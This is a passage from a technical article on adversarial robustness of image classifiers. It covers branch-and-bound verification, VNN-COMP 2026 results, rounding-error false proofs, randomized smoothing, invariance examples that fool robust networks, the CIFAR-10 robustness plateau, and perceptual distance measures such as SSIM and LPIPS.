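| 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Every choice of *α* in the lower line gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust *α* for each unit to try to improve the bound without risking a false proof. It can do this with the same kind of optimiser that trains networks.

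### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are exact in this example because the upper line touches the bent graph at the very picture where the margin is lowest. With several unstable units, that often fails. Suppose the margin depends on one quantity, *t*, which ranges from −1 to 1 within the ball:

margin = 0.6 + 2 ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(*t* + 0.5)

The true lowest margin is 0.1, at *t* = 0, so the decision is safe. But the best linear bound, with *α* at 0.375, is −0.15, which is too low to prove that.

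The verifier can fix this by splitting the ball into a part where *t* is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0. In the first part, both units are stable and the margin is exactly 0.1 + *t*. In the second part, the first unit outputs zero, and the upper line for the other unit gives a margin of at least 0.1 − 0.5*t*. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 throughout the ball, which proves that no input in it changes the decision.

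*Branch and bound* repeats this step as often as necessary:

1. Compute a linear bound for the whole ball. If it is positive, the decision is safe.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and split the problem into the case where its input is positive and the case where it is negative.
3. Compute a new bound for each case, and drop the cases where it is positive.
4. Split the remaining cases again.

If the verifier rules out a counterexample in every case, it has proved that no input within the radius changes the decision. It usually also runs an attack, because a single counterexample ends the search. The method is complete for ReLU networks, since the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed, and a linear problem can be solved exactly. But each split can double the number of cases, so 20 unstable units could produce about a million cases. When the network has only a few inputs, as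 ACAS Xu does, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the units.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest round, held in July. Each question consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and all tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

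Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 2,344.0 points on the 24 main benchmarks. It combines linear bounds, optimised values of *α*, and branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,813.6 points.

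Another entry, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much branching contributes. This deliberately basic tool runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties on the main benchmarks, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN.

Verifiers have also become much faster since 2017. According to Ladner and colleagues, the ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days to settle, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of these questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

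The next table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on the image classification benchmarks. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but come from 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | L-infinity radius or other change | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 1/255 | 200 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
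| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 1/255 | 200 | 69.5% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Small transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Networks trained for certification, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | not reported | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 60 | 45.0% | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| CORA (digits and CIFAR-10) | 575,000–1.1 million | not reported | 180 | 13.9% | 70.6% | 15.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 1/255 to 15/255 | 45 | 0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
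| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them; size not reported | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | small camera movements | 100 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Distorted MNIST digits | 342,000–855,000 | shearing | 72 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |

These percentages do not describe ordinary test pictures. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the benchmarks' designers removed the pictures that plain linear bounds can handle. Of the 60 questions about networks trained for certification, 18 were included because alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. The perfect score for VGG-16 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the changes to the pictures were.

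*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives results for all the test pictures, before any selection. The larger CIFAR-100 network labelled 53.2 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. At a radius of 1/255, an attack left 39.3 percent correct, and plain linear bounds proved 29.9 percent. So branch and bound had about 9 percent of the pictures left to decide. (The 2022 parameter counts are four times those in the table, perhaps because they are really file sizes, with four bytes per parameter.)

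Training strongly affects these figures. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use networks trained with a combination of adversarial training and training on bounds, because networks with ordinary adversarial training could not be verified and training purely on bounds gave low accuracy. A verifier's success on such networks is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on an ordinary classifier of the same size.

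ACT's result on the transformer questions in the 2026 competition deserves suspicion. The tool reported proofs for all 200, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. The designers had already removed pictures with known adversarial examples, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which only seven tools took part and alpha-beta-CROWN won again. Between the two years, the share of questions that alpha-beta-CROWN settled rose from 64.5 to 80.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 87.5 to 88.5 percent on TinyImageNet. It fell from 62.5 to 61.5 percent on the transformers and from 95.6 to 80.0 percent on traffic signs.

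The CIFAR-100 gain may be partly due to easier questions in 2026. The share for another tool, NeuralSAT, also rose on CIFAR-100, from 56.0 to 68.5 percent, even though the organisers list the same version for both years.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most verifiers model exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of the calculations. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Two machines may add the thousands of products in a layer in different orders, so they can give different labels to a picture very close to the decision boundary.

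This caused trouble in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on some hardware but not on the machines used for scoring. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first without the tolerance, with proofs for 190 of the 200 questions. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as false, and NNV came last. In 2026 it proved only 93 and refuted 12.

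Allowing a tolerance creates the opposite problem, because the same question can have both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample. In the two-pixel network, the lowest margin at a radius of 0.1499 is 0.0004, so a proof of safety is correct. If the organisers accepted any picture with a margin below 0.001 as a counterexample, they would have to call that proof false.

Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample now has to lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run it through the network in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tools' proofs stand. The organisers admit that their environment also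 rounds, so a few borderline cases still depend on the choice of software.

The rule makes the scoring fairer, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic still doesn't cover the network people run, which rounds its numbers. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding probably doesn't matter for most pictures, because it can change only decisions whose lowest margin is close to zero.

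Ordinary bugs are a bigger concern. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN. The newcomer Agate had 955, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN's error came on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which suggests that similar errors could go unnoticed on other benchmarks. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

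### How much of a test set has a proof

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no input within the stated radius changes the label. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for certification and describes as state of the art. Four appear here, with results from running alpha-beta-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 pictures.

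| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Network | Unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of 8/255, the best network in these tests has proofs for about 35 percent of pictures. The best network on RobustBench still labels more than twice that share correctly under attack. A developer who wants proofs at this radius has to accept a classifier that mislabels more than 40 percent of unaltered pictures.

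The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04 and 72.62 percent, and the wide network's between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its 1,433 timeouts alone would take more than 16 days on a single machine.

### Randomized smoothing

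Branch and bound has to analyse every layer, so it scales poorly to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the network as a black box and build a new classifier around it. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value of each copy, and runs the copies through the original network. It outputs the label that the network gives most often.

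If the original network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability *p*, and *p* is more than one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label within this L2 radius:

certified radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16. (If the runner-up's probability *q* is known to be smaller than 1 − *p*, the formula *σ*/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)) gives a larger radius.)

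When an attacker shifts the picture by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the networks that could have produced these votes, the winning label loses the most votes in one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, the label keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.99 to no less than 0.91, and only a shift of at least 1.16 could lower it to one half.

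The proof works for an original network of any size or design. No formula based on the votes alone could guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift, some network with the same votes would change its label. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still fail on a tiny change to the input, so a developer has to deploy the voting system to benefit from the proof.

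Voting takes a lot of computation, and nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the program uses the vote counts to calculate a value that *p* exceeds with high confidence. Suppose the user accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a false certificate, *σ* is 0.5 and every vote is for the same label. With 1,000 votes, *p* is at least 0.9931 at that confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 votes, *p* is at least 0.99993, and the radius is 1.91. A hundred times more computation increases the radius by only about 55 percent. Over 10,000 pictures, a one in 1,000 chance of error also allows up to ten false certificates on average.

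More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. A *σ* of 0.5 is half the full range from black to white. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, identify this as a reason why certified radii stay small on large pictures, and they partition the pixels to keep the noisy copies easier to recognise. The trade-off is clear in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results:

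| L2 radius | Best *σ* | Unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures are from 2019, when no other method could certify ImageNet classifiers at full resolution. LipNeXt can now do so with a single pass through the network, but its 2026 certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is 22.4 percent, well below the 37 percent that smoothing had already reached. Unlike smoothing's guarantee, LipNeXt's has no built-in chance of error.

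*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that adding the same amount of Gaussian noise to every pixel certifies only L2 balls, and that researchers have since worked on regions of other shapes.

### The region in the proof and the picture a person sees

A proof covers every picture in the region it names, including pictures no attack would find, but none outside it. The MetaRoom benchmark is closer to everyday conditions than a norm ball because it covers camera movements. But typical movements in it are a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, and a robot's camera moves further than that when the robot drives over a carpet. The proofs, which cover 93 percent of the questions, therefore provide very little evidence about how the classifier handles a change of viewpoint.

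Refutations have a similar limitation, since a single counterexample does not reveal how often the classifier would fail in use.

Verification also assumes that people would give every picture in the region the same label. If people would label some of them differently, a correct proof guarantees that the network gets those pictures wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found such pictures that certified classifiers mislabel.

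## Changes that people notice and the classifier ignores

When a norm ball includes pictures that people would label differently, a larger safe radius can mean more errors. The extreme case is a classifier that labels every digit "3". No attack can change its answer, and a verifier would prove its decisions safe at any radius, but it mislabels nine in ten digits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues use this case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to argue that tests of a network's resistance to small changes should be paired with a measurement of whether it reacts when the content of the picture changes.

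### Different pictures with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and two other researchers had introduced invariance examples a year earlier, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that can run backwards. Most networks discard information between the pixels and the scores, but this one keeps all of it, as 1,000 class scores plus a long list of other numbers that don't affect the decision. The team took the scores from one ImageNet photograph and the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to find the picture that produces this combination. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar results for ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

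They attribute this insensitivity partly to the usual training loss. A network can make this loss small by relying on a few features that predict the label well, and using the rest does not lower the loss further.

These changes had no size limit, which Tramèr and colleagues think makes invariance examples too easy to find. Any unaltered digit that the network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance example for a picture of an 8. The 2019 paper therefore considered only changes within a norm ball, which limits their size. One of its examples is a classifier that turns every pixel fully black or fully white before reading the digit. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is hard to fool. But strokes in a grey just below the threshold vanish, and a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

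### Redrawn digits inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues extended that work into the main experiment on the subject. To change a digit's class by altering few pixels, their program takes these steps:

1. Take all the training digits with a different label, and make shifted, rotated, sheared and resized copies of them.
2. Find the copy closest to the original picture.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the range from black to white, and group them into clusters.
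4. Add different combinations of clusters to the original, and use a generative model of digits to pick the most convincing result.

The successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. For the L-infinity norm, the program blended the original towards a digit of another class without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

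Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70 percent of the raters agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55 percent of digits when it changed few pixels. At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, it succeeded on 21 percent and the hand-made changes on 26 percent. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37 percent and the hand-made changes on 88 percent. So the program missed most of the label changes possible at 0.4, and its figure for 0.3 may be too low as well.

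Several networks were then run on the successful pictures. The first three results columns give the share of these pictures on which each network agreed with people's new label. The last column gives robust accuracy at 0.3, measured as usual against the old label.

| Network | Few pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% |
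| Defence against changes to few pixels | 38% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
| ABS, based on generative models of digits | 58% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Binary-ABS, which also makes pixels black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% | 77% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% | 92% |
| Adversarial training, L2 radius of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% | 1% |

The two networks with the best robust accuracy at 0.3 never agreed with people on the digits redrawn within that radius. That column covers only about 21 pictures, so the undefended network's 33 percent agreement amounts to about seven digits. Still, the undefended network agreed with people most often in all three columns.

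A certified network did no better. Its developers had proved that it labels 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label in 96 percent of cases and agreed with people in 63 percent. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people in 12 percent. A network that never changed its answer would have matched both agreement rates, because people changed their label for 37 percent of the program's digits and 88 percent of the hand-made ones.

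Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people on the redrawn digits fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Choosing a modest radius is unlikely to avoid the problem, because the harm extends beyond the training radius while the added robustness does not. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92 percent robust accuracy at that radius but only 7 percent at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one on digits redrawn at 0.3 or more.

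### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

This happens because distances between pixel values don't match human judgements. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in the L2 norm, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues base a general argument on this mismatch. If a network learns to keep the label "goldfinch" only at distances below 19, it could still mislabel the bird under slightly stronger noise, which would be an adversarial example. If it learns to keep the label at 19 and beyond, it also calls the pineapple a goldfinch, which is an invariance example.

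The argument assumes that some pictures of another class are closer to the original than some pictures of the original's own class. A distance measure for which this was never true would avoid the problem, but it would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. The argument is also narrower than the phrase "fundamental tradeoff" in the paper's title suggests. It shows a limit on what a developer can achieve by enlarging a ball. It does not show that every classifier must make one of the two errors, since a network that labelled pictures as people do would make neither.

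### Features that are too robust

According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can ignore such large changes and still do well on the test set because of the way people clean up datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so redrawn digits like theirs might never appear, however much such data people collected. Cleaning also creates shortcuts. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Because most MNIST pixels are near 0 or 1, a change of 0.4 hardly affects the count.

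They call such features *overly robust* and use a small model to show the effect of these features. The true label depends only on the sign of the first feature, which is +0.5 or −0.5. The second feature is +1 or −1. Its sign matches the label about half the time in the real world, but, say, 95 percent of the time in the cleaned dataset.

A classifier that uses only the second feature is 95 percent accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, so its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is also 95 percent. But a change of just over 0.5 reverses the first feature, which also reverses the true label, so an attacker allowed 0.99 can make the classifier wrong every time.

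Developers who know that a feature is irrelevant can vary it at random during training so that the network cannot rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by slightly rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### The 90 percent plateau on CIFAR-10

The perturbation radii used on MNIST are large, and the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is only about a tenth of MNIST's 0.3. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) came to the same problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by asking why robust accuracy on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 70 percent.

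They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificially generated pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. One of these, for generated pictures of perfect quality, is:

loss = 6.69 / *N*^0.24 + 9.89 / *D*^0.23 + 0.48

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. Ten times more parameters reduce the first term by about 42 percent, and ten times more pictures reduce the second by about 41 percent. Neither affects the 0.48. A second fit converts loss to accuracy under attack:

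accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8 percent, which is the predicted plateau. It is a rough figure. Another of their formulas has 0.52 as its last term, which gives 86.8 percent, and the best network they trained scored 73.71 percent, so the prediction goes well beyond the data. With pictures from one of the better generators of the time, the plateau would be about 84 percent. (The fits use a weaker attack than AutoAttack, which would lower these figures by about a point.)

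Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network. The estimate assumes the training methods of 2024, and they conclude that progress will require better algorithms and network designs.

Even without adversarial training, larger networks withstand attacks better than smaller ones. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. But these attacks were random noise, masks and ordinary corruptions, which are much easier to withstand than the worst changes a search can find. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the fitted line reaches a success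 rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters.

To find out what the plateau meant, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled the attacked pictures and rated their confidence. The three people were right on about 64 percent of the pictures on average. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent.

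This is the source of the claim that about 10 percent of attacked pictures no longer fit their label. The team also made a stricter count, which treated a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3 percent of the test set. The same people also mislabelled more than one in ten of these pictures in their unaltered form, so the attack did not cause all of the human errors.

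The human figure matches the predicted plateau, so the two may have the same cause, but three colleagues and an extrapolated curve are weak evidence for this. The evidence is stronger that some pictures no longer fit their original label after a change of 8/255, which is a problem for every benchmark that keeps that label.

Such a benchmark can record both false failures and false successes. On 39 percent of the invalid pictures, about 280 in all, the network and most of the people chose the same new class, yet the benchmark counts these as failures. It counts a false success when people change their label and the network doesn't. The team could not have found any false successes, because they checked only the network's failures and assumed that people would give every other picture its original label.

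Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimated human score to 96.46 percent. This is only a partial repair, because this network had misclassified every removed picture, so its score could only go up, and because an attack on another network would make different pictures invalid. A network that scored far above 90 percent on the old labels would probably be ignoring changes that people can see. The best published results are still around 75 percent, so for now higher scores on CIFAR-10 probably mean fewer errors.

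### Whether the usual radii are small enough

The obvious reply is to choose a radius too small to change anyone's mind. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the usual radii already meet this condition. They measured the L-infinity distance between the closest training pictures with different labels, after setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures:

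| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be accurate and withstand every change smaller than *r* by returning the class that contains the nearest picture. This works because such a change leaves a picture less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, and that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

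However, these are distances between pictures in the dataset, and a ball also contains pictures that nobody has collected. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes this objection, and the results for the redrawn digits confirm it. A radius of 0.3 looks safe by this test because it is less than half of MNIST's 0.737, which is about 0.37. Yet at that radius, people changed their label on 21 to 26 percent of the altered digits.

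The smallest distance also depends on how many pictures the researchers compare. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found 0.27, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set. For traffic signs, the 2020 paper reports 0.07, or about 18 steps of 1/255. Balls of radius 8/255 around the two closest signs from different classes therefore barely stay apart, and they would overlap at 15/255, the largest radius in the traffic-sign questions of the 2026 verification competition. Class separation is also a poor guide to choosing a training radius. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the radius that worked best on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the one that class separation suggested.

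According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered pictures more than 80 percent of the time at 8/255. But Bartoldson and colleagues' count suggests that visible changes of this size usually don't alter the label. The usual CIFAR-10 radius therefore seems acceptable for most pictures and too large for some.

Researchers still mostly choose the radius by convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most datasets because earlier work did. For greyscale pictures of tissue, it uses 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the true label. That is sensible, but it applies the same radius to every image in the dataset.

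A recent theorem gives some support for using small radii. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the best possible two-class classifier with the best one under attacks of radius *ε*. If the first classifier's decision boundary is smooth, the second's is at most a constant times *ε* away. If it has corners, the limit is a constant times √*ε*. Halving the radius therefore halves the limit in the smooth case and lowers it by about 29 percent in the case with corners.

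The theorem allows classifiers of any complexity, and its standard is the best classifier for the data, not a person. It therefore gives little assurance about redrawn digits that never appear in the data. The version for finite data also requires exponentially more training pictures as the number of pixel values in each picture grows. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the required number of pictures would be thousands of digits long.

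### Training and testing for both errors

Developers can also train on invariance examples directly, if they have human labels for them. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, asked ten people to label 500 digits made with Tramèr and colleagues' program. They then tested an MNIST network on digits redrawn by hand and on adversarial examples with a radius of 0.3:

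| Training | Unaltered digits | Adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both at once gains 13 points on invariance examples and loses 10 on adversarial examples. This seems to improve the trade-off without removing it. The human labels were essential, because when the team retrained the ordinary network with the program's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 percent.

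Classifiers can also confidently label pictures that people cannot recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 pictures as much as possible while keeping the network's label. At an L2 distance of 16, a typical change of about 74/255 per colour value, the network still gave the original label with nearly full confidence. A second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5 percent of the pictures, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap. Random noise of the same size made the pictures even harder to recognise, so the attack is notable for the first network's confidence rather than for the damage to the picture. Adversarial training did not help. Checks based on the network's confidence caught none of these pictures. A check on its internal features caught all of them, but Borji could adapt the attack to evade it.

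Researchers can also produce test pictures with a generative model and have people confirm that the pictures still fit their labels. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 MNIST pictures when the generator ran without restrictions. Keeping its output closer to typical digits raised the accepted share to at most 80 percent. Even then, a fifth of the apparent failures would have come from pictures the assessors rejected.

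Human checks are too slow to use at every training step. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) look for a substitute. They work on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, at which some attacked pictures still look like their original class and others begin to look like a different one. In one example, a frog has started to look like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to label all such pictures "frog", and raising its perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81 to 65 percent.

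Addepalli and colleagues' method alternates between two kinds of attacked picture. For the first, the attack must keep a computed perceptual distance small, and the network learns to keep its label. For the second, the attack doesn't have this restriction, and the training target blends the network's output on the original with its output on a more heavily changed version. The network's output can therefore move part of the way towards a new label, such as "deer". They report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. But nobody labelled the attacked pictures, so the method works only as well as the perceptual distance and the network's own output predict what a person would see.

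## Distance measures that follow human judgements of similarity

Addepalli and colleagues' method depends on a *perceptual distance*, a number computed from two images that should be small when people find them similar and large when they don't. The Lp norms often don't behave this way. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, on a black background. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The change measures 40 in L0, about 6.3 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity (the maximum possible), yet people still read a 1 and probably wouldn't notice the move.

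The redrawn digits that people relabelled in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment were closer to their originals than the shifted 1 is to its original. Some differed by a median of 25 pixels (an L2 distance of at most 5), and others by an L-infinity distance of 0.3 or 0.4. Under any of these norms, a ball large enough to include the shifted 1 also includes many changes that turn one digit into another.

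Closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this point and proposes consulting a person during the search for an adversarial example. Each search takes only a few rounds but still requires a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the examples of slight rotations, which are large in Lp norms but hard to see, and the removal of an important edge, which is small in Lp norms but can change what people see.

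Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter tested Lp norms on people in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi write in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that the study showed that Lp balls poorly approximate the set of changes people cannot see.

### From pixel statistics to network features

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of two pictures by their statistics:

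SSIM = (2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂))

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are their variances, and *σ*₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

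SSIM can distinguish changes that have the same size in both L2 and L-infinity. In a window of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, adding 0.1 to every value gives an SSIM of 0.98. Raising the first and third values by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 turns the smooth ramp into a two-tone edge (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7) and gives an SSIM of 0.89. Both changes measure 0.2 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity.

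SSIM still compares pixels at fixed positions, so it copes badly with shifts and warps. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed using the activations of a neural network instead. Their distance, *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS), takes four steps:

1. Run both pictures through a network trained for another purpose, such as classifying ImageNet, and record the activations at several layers.
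2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, and add up the layers.

The weights come from human judgements. For one network, VGG, there are only 1,472 of them, and the network itself stays as it was.

To test the distance, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing programs. They collected about 484,000 judgements, each taking roughly three seconds, in a dataset called BAPPS. The next table gives the average agreement with people over six test sets, before any weights were fitted to the judgements.

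| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| L2 | 63.2% |
| VGG activations | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet activations | 68.6% |
| AlexNet activations | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

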